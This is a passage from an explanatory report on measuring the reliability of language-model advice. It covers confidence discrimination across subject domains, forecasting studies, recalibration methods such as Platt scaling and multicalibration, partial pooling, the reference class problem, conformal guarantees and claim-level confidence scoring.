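| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 |

When Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, the professional group came first every time. Formal reasoning was in the bottom two 93% of the time and natural science 92%. The order of the groups in between is much less certain. After correction for the number of comparisons, the professional group was clearly ahead of every group except factual recall, and no other pair of groups clearly differed.

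If an advisor has no track record of its own, a user can assume by default that its stated confidence on multiple-choice questions is probably somewhat more informative in professional subjects than in mathematics or physics. A single confidence cut-off for all subjects will therefore work less well in mathematics and physics.

The default applies to the group as a whole and may not hold for every subject in it. Subjects in the same group were no more alike in how well confidence worked than subjects in different groups, with an average correlation of 0.17 in both cases. A user therefore can't assume that confidence will work as well in accounting as in medicine just because both are professional subjects.

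The results for a single model are much weaker. Cacioli split the questions into random halves and compared each model's pattern across the six groups in one half with its pattern in the other. The median correlation was 0.16, where 1 would mean an identical pattern and 0 no relation. Overall discrimination was more repeatable, with a correlation of 0.87 between halves across the models. So a user can choose between two models by their overall discrimination, but the scores in this study aren't a good reason to trust one model's confidence more in history than in physics.

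The patterns are unstable because good models make few mistakes, and discrimination depends on comparing right answers with wrong ones. The median combination of model and group had 20 errors, and 28 of the 198 combinations had fewer than ten. GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 on formal reasoning, but its 95% interval is 0.45 to 0.63.

A repeat test of one model, GLM-5, suggests that the instability comes more from the choice of questions than from inconsistency in the model's answers. GLM-5 answered the same 598 questions again three months later, and its scores in the six groups correlated at 0.75 with the earlier ones. That figure is rough because it is based on only six pairs of scores.

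Some gaps between a model's scores in different domains are too large for sampling error to explain easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.89 on professional questions and 0.49 on natural science, and the two intervals are far apart. But this was the widest gap among 33 models, and the widest of many gaps usually shrinks when models are tested on new questions.

A software error can also produce a convincing but false profile. The first version of the study reported that GPT-oss-120B's confidence was almost uninformative, with a score of 0.53. The program that extracted the confidence had found none in 980 of the model's 1,500 answers and had filled in 50 for each. Without the filled-in values, the score is 0.80.

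### Question types and unknowable facts

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, grouped questions by the kind of mistake they invite instead of by subject. They wrote 50 four-choice questions of each of four types: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of a particular word in a well-known text, and unknowable questions. One unknowable question asked for the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

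Nearly all of the 15 models were accurate and well calibrated on the calculations. The worst-calibrated model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall but slightly underconfident on unknowable questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. A user could improve its confidence estimates by raising all of them, although the best adjustment might still differ by type.

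On unknowable questions, the better models usually gave a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, but were right much more often, possibly because some wrong options were easy to rule out. They had identified the type of question in advance, which a claim-level signal requires, but their confidence was too low. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 28% right, close to guessing.

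On word recall, OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models often declined to quote copyrighted books, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. Those models' scores therefore partly reflect their copyright policies.

### Forecasts of events

News helps forecasts in some domains and hurts them in others, according to *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026). The study tested four models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 150 questions from forecasting sites, 25 in each of six categories. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten excerpts from articles published before the question was created. The table shows the share of yes/no answers that were right.

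| Category | Four-model average, no news | Four-model average, news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sport | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

On average across the four models, news improved accuracy in finance and sport and reduced it in technology and entertainment. GPT-5, the newest model, was never less accurate with news, so the drops came from the older models. Each question counts for four percentage points, and most of GPT-5's changes amount to a single question. The table is therefore a poor reason to withhold technology news from a current advisor.

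The errors that Karkar and Chopra describe are more useful than the category averages. One model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 would not be above 6,050 on a given day, then changed its answer when given news of record highs. Another treated talk of higher tariffs on China as policy. A third, asked when MATS applications would open, correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme, but after it was given the news, it interpreted MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show. A user can watch for rumours and ambiguous names in any domain.

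The study also reports calibration by category, but those figures are hard to interpret because a model that answered "no" could give either its confidence in that answer or the chance of "yes". The paper's examples include both.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used a much larger set of 3,000 Polymarket questions and gave six models only the question, without news or prices. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216.

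Li and colleagues conclude that the category of a question matters far more than which Claude model answers it. The evidence is reasonably good for sport and weather, which had 243 and 115 questions. Three of the four Claude models scored about 0.20 on sport and 0.13 on weather, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a smaller gap in the same direction.

The weather questions may simply have been easier to predict. Li and colleagues compared the models with the overall frequency of "yes" rather than the frequency in each category, so the scores don't measure the models' skill in each one.

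Scores are less reliable in categories with fewer questions. Among categories with at least 20 questions, geopolitics was Claude Opus 4.1's best, at 0.102, and Claude Opus 4.6's worst, at 0.229. Both models answered the same 34 geopolitics questions. The whole gap could come from five or six events that didn't happen, if Opus 4.1 gave each a 10% chance and Opus 4.6 gave each 90%. Finance and entertainment had only 14 questions each. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), where models trade on prediction markets, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 67% success rate in politics is based on three markets, and Claude Opus 4.5's 100% in cryptocurrency is based on two.

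Even where classes really differ, treating them separately may gain little. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined the forecasts of four open models with an existing forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical program. Their 4,974 questions came from nine sources, such as Polymarket and a database of economic statistics. One set of weights for all sources gave a Brier score of 0.0743, and fitting the weights separately for each source improved it by 1.5%, to 0.0732. The gain is statistically clear, but it may be smaller than 0.001, the smallest gain that Tiwari and colleagues had decided in advance would matter in practice.

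### Recalibrating scientific forecasts by field

Separate treatment helped much more in an October 2026 study of biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 2,000 hypotheses in each of three fields:

- Drug effects: whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
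- Gene dependency: whether a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow.
- Genetic associations: whether a genetic variant shifts a trait, such as a blood measurement, in a stated direction.

The models read 2 to 16 earlier results and gave the probability that a further experiment would support the hypothesis. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half were supported. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

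They then recalibrated the probabilities separately in each field with a standard method called Platt scaling:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. The values of a and b were fitted on half of a field's hypotheses and applied to the other half, and then the halves were swapped. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

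| Field | Discrimination | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Gene dependency | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Genetic associations | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Before recalibration, the model's forecasts of gene dependency were worse than always answering 50%. Afterwards they were the best of the three, because the model already ranked those hypotheses well. A user who had seen only the original Brier scores would have ignored the model in the field where it ranked hypotheses best. GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score on gene dependency also improved, from 0.27 to 0.18.

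A single correction for all three fields would probably have done worse. The forecasts of drug effects were far too low, and a correction large enough to fix them would have pushed many forecasts of genetic associations too high.

Some of the difference between fields may come from how Igoe and colleagues selected the hypotheses. In the original data, about 10% of the gene and cell-line pairs are dependencies and about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect. A model whose probabilities reflected these rates would give probabilities that were too low on a test in which half the hypotheses are supported. Moving from a 10% rate to a 50% rate multiplies the odds by nine, so a probability of 30% that was reasonable at the original rate becomes 79%. The genetic associations came from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, and the model's probabilities for them needed little correction.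 But telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration only modestly, so the selection of hypotheses probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Recalibrating separately for each field requires known outcomes from that field. Igoe and colleagues had 1,000 for each fit, but fewer may be enough. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program that estimates whether a language model's answer is right. After recalibration with about 100 labelled answers from domains left out of its training, the program's average calibration error in those domains was 0.05.

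Training on other fields can replace some of these outcomes, but only for calibration. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model on two fields and tested it on the third. The model gained 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration from training on all three, but almost none of the improvement in separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Calibration may have carried over unusually well because, in every field, half the hypotheses were supported.

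### What a domain label may stand in for

A domain may predict reliability only because its questions tend to share some other feature. Domain labels are also partly arbitrary. Half of the later questions in Li and colleagues' study were labelled "other". *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) assigned markets with several tags to whichever domain came first in the alphabet, so a question about both climate and politics counted as climate.

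A tester can separate the effect of a domain from that of a feature that tends to accompany it by changing the feature while keeping the domain the same. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, using 12,000 factual questions in six domains. They kept the question templates the same but varied the number of correct answers, for example by asking for one winner of an award over a shorter or longer period. They measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed.

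On questions with one correct answer, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48% of the time and its confidence averaged 51%. On questions with six, it was right 62% of the time, but its confidence fell to 36% because it gave different correct answers. A domain with many such questions would make the model look underconfident even if the subject had no effect. The model's confidence hardly fell when Wang and colleagues asked it to state its confidence as a number, so the problem also depends on how the tester measures confidence.

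Difficulty, another possible explanation, doesn't fit the *Atlas* results well. Professional questions had the lowest accuracy, at 83%, and the most informative confidence, while humanities questions had the highest accuracy, at 92%. Difficulty could still explain the differences in accuracy, which a tester could check by comparing questions from different domains that the same share of other models had answered correctly.

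The amount of training text could matter too. Li and colleagues used trading volume as a rough measure of an event's prominence. Every Claude model did slightly better on the most heavily traded markets than on the least traded ones when the questions were old enough that their outcomes could be in the training data, but slightly worse when the questions were later. Extensive coverage may therefore help a model recall what happened without helping it forecast. The differences are small, and prominent events may also be harder to predict.

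If models do badly in a domain because it changes quickly, giving them current information should narrow the gap with other domains. In Karkar and Chopra's study, the four models' average accuracy was 21 points higher in technology than in finance when they had no news, and about equal in the two domains when they did. But the gap closed partly because news made the technology forecasts worse, so outdated knowledge of finance explains only part of the change.

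Tiwari and colleagues found that the weight given to language models varied with participation, even within a single source. They ranked the questions from each market or crowd by number of participants or amount traded. The models' combined weight in the final forecast was 0.20 in the quarter with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A model's forecast may therefore add information beyond the price in a thinly traded market but almost none in a busy one, even if both markets are about politics.

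A domain label that stands in for another feature is still useful as long as the two remain correlated. If an advisor's good record on housing comes from large cities with plenty of published data, that record would be a poor guide for a renter in a small town. Multicalibration, which allows overlapping groups, could account for both the subject and the amount of data if there were enough outcomes for each.

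Whether a claim can be checked is the hardest feature to separate from its domain, because reliability scores come only from claims that people can check. Prediction markets use questions with clear outcomes, so a score for politics mostly reflects questions such as who will win an election, not why voters changed their minds. A score for housing would probably rest on forecasts like the renter's third claim, not on explanations like the second.

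## How finely reliability can be measured

Dividing an advisor's record into classes helps a user only if it changes what they do, and every division leaves fewer outcomes in each class. The right number of classes therefore depends on the decision and on how much data there is.

### What finer classes are worth

Suppose an advisor is right on 95% of one half of its claims and 65% of the other half, or 80% overall. Acting on a claim gains 1 if the claim is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. If a claim has a chance p of being right, the average gain from acting on it is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive when p is above 75%.

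A user with global trust expects every claim to be right 80% of the time, acts on all of them and gains 0.2 per claim. A user who knows the two rates acts only on the first class, gaining 0.8 on average each time. That class makes up half of the total, so this user gains 0.4 per claim when averaged over all claims. The extra 0.2 comes from ignoring the second class, where acting loses 0.4 per claim.

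With different stakes, the same knowledge can be worth more or nothing at all.

| Loss from acting on a wrong claim | Acting pays above | Gain per claim, global trust | Gain per claim, granular trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0.225 |
| 30 | 97% | 0 | 0 |

If the loss from acting on a wrong claim is only 1, both users act on every claim. If it is 30, neither acts on any. The distinction matters only when the break-even point lies between 65% and 95%. It helps most at 80%, where a user who knows only the overall rate is indifferent between acting and not acting.

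Further divisions tend to add less. With a loss of 3, splitting the 95% class into claims that are right 97% and 93% of the time changes no decision. Splitting the 65% class into halves that are right 80% and 50% of the time lets the user act on the better half, which raises the gain from 0.40 to 0.45. A user who could identify every correct claim would gain 0.80.

### How many outcomes the classes need

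These users knew the true rates, but a tester has to estimate them. If an advisor gets 80 of 100 claims right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, so the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, giving a range of 72% to 88%. A user whose break-even point is 75% can't yet be sure that acting on the advice is worthwhile. With only ten outcomes, the margin is about 25 points, and getting it below 5 points takes about 250 outcomes.

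Yes/no forecasts, numerical forecasts and recommendations, each divided into four horizons and ten domains, make 120 classes. Reported facts and explanations have no horizon, so dividing them by domain adds only 20. At 100 outcomes per class, the 140 classes need 14,000 outcomes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats 100 to 1,000 results per subdomain as a small sample. Measuring calibration also requires a separate rate for each level of stated confidence. Ten-year forecasts and recommendations take ten years to check, however many testers there are.

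Forecasts with related outcomes tell us less about an advisor's reliability than the same number of independent ones. If an advisor forecasts next quarter's house prices in 100 towns, one national downturn can make most of the forecasts wrong together. With a correlation of just 0.1 between any two results, the 100 forecasts give about as much information as nine independent ones.

With many classes, luck alone also produces large differences in measured reliability. If all 200 classes had a true reliability of 80%, and a tester checked 100 claims in each, the best class would typically score about 90% and the worst about 69%. In Cacioli's *Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, this kind of sampling error made individual models' patterns across subjects unstable.

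Acting on such differences can be worse than ignoring them. Suppose every class is right 80% of the time, and a user with a break-even point of 75% trusts only the classes that get at least eight of ten test claims right. About a third of the classes would fail by chance, and the user's gain would fall from 0.20 to 0.14 per claim.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found a similar problem in predictions of how Alzheimer's disease develops. When the study calibrated prediction ranges separately for each subgroup of patients, the ranges contained too few of the actual outcomes in 71% of the high-risk subgroups. In one rare subgroup, the ranges missed actual outcomes and were as little as a fifth of the width of those calibrated on pooled data.

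### Records that go out of date

A track record describes the advisor version that produced it. Studies published in 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 5 and 5.5. If versions change this often, even a class of three-month forecasts may have few known outcomes when the next version is released.

An old record can understate or overstate an advisor's current reliability. A user relying on Metaculus's 2025 results would now trust the bots too little, because the bots have since almost caught up with the professionals. If an update made an advisor worse at some task, a user relying on its old record would trust it too much on that task. Finer classes make such changes harder to detect, because enough new outcomes take longer to accumulate in each class.

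### The reference class problem

Even a large, current record doesn't determine which class to put a claim in. The logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that any person or event has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. An insurer estimating how long a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis will live could use the death rate of Englishmen, of fifty-year-olds or of people with tuberculosis, and each would give a different answer.

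The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works when the classes nest, but many classes only overlap. In this invented record, the advisor stated every claim with 70% confidence, including the renter's third claim, that local house prices would fall next quarter. The renter should wait if the true chance of a fall is above 60%.

| Class that includes the third claim | Outcomes | Right |
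|---|---|---|
| Quarterly forecasts | 400 | 55% |
| Claims about housing | 250 | 72% |
| Quarterly forecasts about housing | 4 | 3 of 4 |

The renter should buy now going by the first row, but wait going by the second. Neither class contains the other. The class in the third row is narrower than both, but its four outcomes are far too few to rely on.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the difficulty arises for all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency within a class. He treats probabilities as fundamentally relative to a condition, so 55% can be the correct chance given that the claim is a quarterly forecast, and 72% the correct chance given that it is about housing. Both can be correct, but the renter still has to decide which to act on.

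A statistical rule can at least make the choice between reference classes consistent. A University of Kent blog post discusses E. K. Cheng's 2009 proposal for legal cases, which was to make this choice with methods such as Akaike's information criterion. The criterion scores a set of classes by how well it fits past outcomes, minus a penalty for each extra rate estimated. If an advisor gets nine of ten claims right in one class and seven of ten in another, the criterion favours a single rate of 80% for both. With 27 of 30 and 21 of 30, the shares are the same but the criterion favours separate rates. Two people with the same data and candidate classes will therefore make the same choice, but it may change as more outcomes arrive.

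The problem is also less serious across many claims than for a single one. Suppose one program gives each of 1,000 claims a 72% chance of being right and another gives each of them 55%. Whatever share turns out right, at least one program will be off by 8.5 points or more, so a tester can reject or correct it. But the tester can't tell from the outcomes what the chance was for the renter's claim.

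### Borrowing from other classes

Partial pooling is a compromise between a class's own record and the overall one:

estimate = (number right in the class + w × overall rate) / (outcomes in the class + w)

The weight w is the number of outcomes that the overall rate counts for. If an advisor's overall rate is 80% and w is 20, getting 6 of 10 claims right in a class gives an estimate of (6 + 16)/30, or 73%, for that class. Getting 600 of 1,000 right would give 60.4%, because the overall rate has little effect when a class has plenty of data.

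The weight should depend on how much the classes' true rates differ. A weight of 20 suits classes whose true rates typically differ from 80% by about 9 points. If the typical difference is only 3 points, the weight should be about 177, and the estimate for the class with 6 of 10 rises to 79%. Global trust is the extreme case, where the classes don't differ and the weight is infinite.

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this method on four small language models. They replaced the overall rate with a prediction of the model's accuracy on each topic, based on features such as its average confidence there. They made their estimates from small samples of large question sets, sometimes with only ten questions on a topic, and compared them with the model's accuracy on the full set. Pooling reduced the average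 squared error by about 30% compared with using each topic's own results alone, roughly the gain from asking 40% more questions. The 95% intervals were also about 20% narrower, though some contained the true accuracy slightly less than 95% of the time.

Most of the useful information came from knowing which model had answered and how confident it was. Removing information about the topic's content made little difference. Fogliato and colleagues explain that the predictions varied between models but hardly at all between topics for the same model. Borrowing therefore works well when the classes differ so little that there is little reason to separate them.

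Pooling works badly for a small class that really is different. If an advisor gets only 4 of 10 ten-year forecasts right, pooling them with all its claims at a weight of 20 gives an estimate of 67%. If the true rate is 40%, that estimate is 27 points too high, and a user with a break-even point of 60% would wrongly act. Pooling them with other forecasts instead, which are right 55% of the time in this example, gives 50%. Choosing what to pool with is a smaller version of the reference class problem.

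*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) studied this trade-off in educational tests, where some groups of students are very small. It compared ordinary pooling with an adaptive method that borrows less when groups seem to differ. The adaptive method's intervals contained the true group average more often, but they were wider, and its estimates were somewhat less precise. In the smallest groups, heavy borrowing still increased the error when a group differed from the data it borrowed.

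Testers can use the same formula to carry an old version's record over to a new one. If the old version was right 70% of the time and the new one has got 9 of 10 claims right, a weight of 20 gives an estimate of (9 + 14)/30, or 77%. The old record matters less with every new outcome. A major update calls for a lower weight, but testers may be unable to tell how low until the outcomes arrive.

### Calibrating many overlapping classes at once

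Partial pooling estimates a rate for each class, but doesn't say what to do when a claim belongs to several. Multicalibration does. In symbols, it requires that for every group S in the chosen collection, and every score v that a program gives to claims in S,

|share of those claims that are right − v| ≤ α

where α is the largest error allowed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues leave some room for combinations of group and score that contain very few cases. They also explain why the collection can't include every possible group. That would require essentially perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample.

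Their algorithm starts with any set of scores and corrects them repeatedly. A common version works as follows:

1. Sort the claims by score, for example into ten ranges.
2. For each combination of group and score, compare the score with the share of claims that were right.
3. Find the combination where a correction would help most, counting both the size of the gap and the number of claims.
4. Change the score of those claims to the share that were right.
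5. Repeat until every remaining gap is within the limit.

Each correction lowers the Brier score on the data used. If a group with 10% of the claims has a score of 80% but its claims are right 60% of the time, correcting it lowers the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. Because each correction lowers the Brier score, calibrating more groups doesn't require giving up overall accuracy.

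In the renter's example, all the claims start at 70%. Lowering the 400 quarterly forecasts, including the third claim, to 55% brings the biggest improvement. Only four housing claims are now scored 55%, too few to justify another correction, so the third claim stays there. The scores of both large classes now match their records closely. But the renter gets 55% because the quarterly forecasts had the larger gap, and nothing shows that 55% is the true chance for this claim.

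Overlapping groups are cheap in data, but rare groups are expensive. The simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give on the number of outcomes is proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α⁶γ⁶)

where γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. Going from 200 groups to 40,000 only doubles this bound, but halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 64. The bound covers the worst case, and they improve on it in the same paper, so an actual test could need far fewer outcomes.

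### Grouping answers by how the model reasoned

The most useful way to group answers may be unrelated to their subject. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They asked the model whether each of its answers was correct and used the probability it gave to "True" as the starting score. Then they calibrated the scores within groups based on the question's topic, the written reasoning or both. A second model created the reasoning groups by answering ten yes/no questions about the text, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

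Scores that were calibrated by topic could still be far off for groups of answers within a topic. On one set of computer-security questions, the scores averaged 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. But when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These figures imply only 87 answers, but chance would not easily explain a difference of about 40 points.

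The table shows Brier scores on questions that the researchers had not used for calibration.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

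Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0%. On three of the four tests, the reasoning groups alone did almost as well as both together. But 65% to 86% of the total improvement came from a single correction for all answers, so a developer with little data should start with that correction.

Even the single correction depends on having the right data. Qwen3-8B got 83% of the MMLU questions right but only 21% of those in PopQA, which asks about less familiar facts. When Fedorova and colleagues fitted the corrections for topic and reasoning on PopQA and applied them to MMLU, the Brier score was 0.269, worse than with no correction. The transferred corrections improved on the original scores in the other 11 pairings of tests. The reasoning groups usually transferred better without the topics, perhaps because expressing doubt means about the same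 thing on any subject. All four tests use short questions with known answers, so they don't show whether the method would work for forecasts.

### Why no guarantee can cover every single claim

A user might want a guarantee about a particular claim, rather than an average for its class. A program could give an interval for the chance that the claim is right, with a guarantee that 95% of such intervals contain the true chance. Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that these intervals can't be precise if the guarantee must hold without any assumptions about the data and no case ever repeats exactly. If every claim really had an 80% chance of being right, the intervals would be at least 87.5 percentage points wide on average, however much data the program had.

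Two hypothetical worlds show why. In the first, every claim has an 80% chance of being right. In the second, 80% of claims are certain to be right and the rest are certain to be wrong, with no visible pattern. Each claim has only one outcome, so the records look the same in both worlds. But in the second, every claim's true chance is 0% or 100%, so a program that can't tell which claims are which must usually include both values to meet its guarantee.

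Numerical predictions have a similar limit. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for everyone under 25. Without assumptions about the data, a guarantee of being right 95% of the time for each individual patient would require ranges that are infinitely wide on average. A guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients is hardly more useful, because it requires ranges about as wide as those that are right for 99.5% of patients overall.

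Reasonable assumptions can narrow the intervals. If similar claims have similar chances of being right, a program can use results from some of them to estimate the chance for another. Partial pooling relies on this kind of assumption, so its intervals are only as trustworthy as the assumption.

The alternative is to make guarantees about groups chosen in advance. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, proved that calibration without assumptions is possible only if the program sorts cases into separate bins, such as all claims with scores between 70% and 80%. Platt scaling, which greatly improved the forecasts of biology experiments, often works but can't have this guarantee because it adjusts scores along a continuous curve. Even with bins, the guarantee applies only to the average across each bin, so some claims in a bin can be more reliable than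 others. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that, for language models, an average guarantee can be too cautious on easy prompts and not cautious enough on hard ones.

Guaranteeing the reliability of a whole class of claims takes a moderate amount of data. To be 95% sure that fewer than 10% of the claims in a class are wrong, a tester needs at least 29 outcomes, all of them right. To be 95% sure of this for 200 classes at once, the tester needs at least 79 in each. If any of the tested claims are wrong, the tester needs more outcomes.

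*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested such guarantees on multiple-choice questions. Its program answers only when a model's uncertainty is below a threshold. It sets a separate threshold for each group with at least 30 examples, so that at most 10% of the answers given are wrong. The program tries the narrowest group first, such as hard questions on one subject. If that group has no usable threshold or the model's uncertainty isn't below it, the program tries a broader group, and if none works, it declines to answer.

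A moderate change in the mix of questions pushed a group's error rate over the limit in up to 47% of trials when all questions shared one threshold. When each group had its own threshold, two of the three models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on the easier of two tests. Removing the groups based on difficulty brought violations back to about 11%, the same as with a single threshold, so difficulty again mattered more than subject.

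But this also reduced the share of questions the program answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder test, one of the two models stopped answering, and the other still slightly exceeded the limit. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) applies group guarantees to conformal filtering, in which a program removes doubtful claims from an answer. The paper also notes that stronger guarantees usually require more caution. These guarantees can also go out of date. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompts, they had to recalibrate the thresholds on new examples to restore the guarantee.

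## How a reliability signal for a single claim is made

A record of past claims helps the renter only if a program can attach it to the claims in a new answer. That takes five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Sort the claims by type.
3. Give each claim a score that tends to be higher for right claims than for wrong ones.
4. Convert the score into a probability, using past claims with known outcomes.
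5. Show the result to the user.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. A language model splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words and replaces pronouns with names. A verifier, which can be another model or a web search, checks each claim, and a formula fitted to earlier answers turns the verifier's output into a probability. The procedure skips the second step and was tested only on factual questions.

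### Splitting and sorting the claims

A short claim can leave out a condition that the original sentence depended on. Suppose the advisor writes, "If you expect to move again within three years, you should delay buying." A program that extracts only "You should delay buying" turns advice for some renters into advice for all of them, and every later step scores the wrong claim.

An advisor can also lose a condition earlier, while summarising its sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a research agent to state the setting in which each conclusion holds and to report disagreements between sources instead of silently picking a side. Such a prompt helps only if the splitting program keeps each condition attached to its claim.

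The result also depends on the size of the pieces. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares scoring methods. It reports that 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were right, but only 46% of the sentences were. A sentence held about five claims, and one error could make the whole sentence wrong.

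Sorting claims by type is hard because grammar is a poor guide. "The central bank expects rates to fall to 5% by spring" is a reported fact about the bank's forecast. "House prices are heading for a fall" is a forecast, even though it is in the present tense. If the program files this second claim under reported facts, the next steps will use the advisor's record on facts, which is probably much better than its record on forecasts.

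### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the confidence a model states when asked. On easy factual questions, this score can separate right answers from wrong ones very well. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Discrimination was close to perfect, at 0.94 and 0.96, but these figures are rough because each model made only eight or nine mistakes.

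The level of stated confidence is less trustworthy. It averaged 88% in Michael and colleagues' tests, nine points above accuracy. Models that reason at length before answering were better at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the question. On the questions about age at death, their confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. The other models also gave a multiple of 5% about nine times in ten, so their numbers are less precise than they look.

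In some specialist work, a model's stated confidence is almost useless for judging whether its answer is right. *VIALS* (2026) tested how well models interpret images from the life sciences. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for more than 96% of their answers, and at most 30% of those confident answers were right.

Stated confidence also depends on how someone asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request but kept the answer the same, stated confidence crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models identical answers, presented as either the model's own or the user's. On average, the models stated 18 percentage points more confidence in answers presented as their own. A developer can therefore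 reduce overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's.

A second score uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a common score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a claim has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.36^(1/3), or about 0.71. But a low probability may only mean that the same claim could be worded in several ways. A model that always predicts lower prices may write "fall" half the time and "drop" the other half, so each word gets a probability of 0.5.

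The training that turns a model into an assistant also distorts these probabilities. The six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions had an average calibration error of 0.06 before this training and 0.22 after it, in the chat format that most people use.

A third score, agreement between repeated answers, avoids the problem of wording by comparing meanings. A program asks the same question several times and checks how far the new answers support the claim. Semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures how widely the meanings vary. The program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates

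semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose the renter's advisor answers a question about mortgage rates ten times. If eight answers mean 6.5%, in various wordings, and two mean 6.8%, the entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that semantic entropy detected errors consistently better than token probabilities did.

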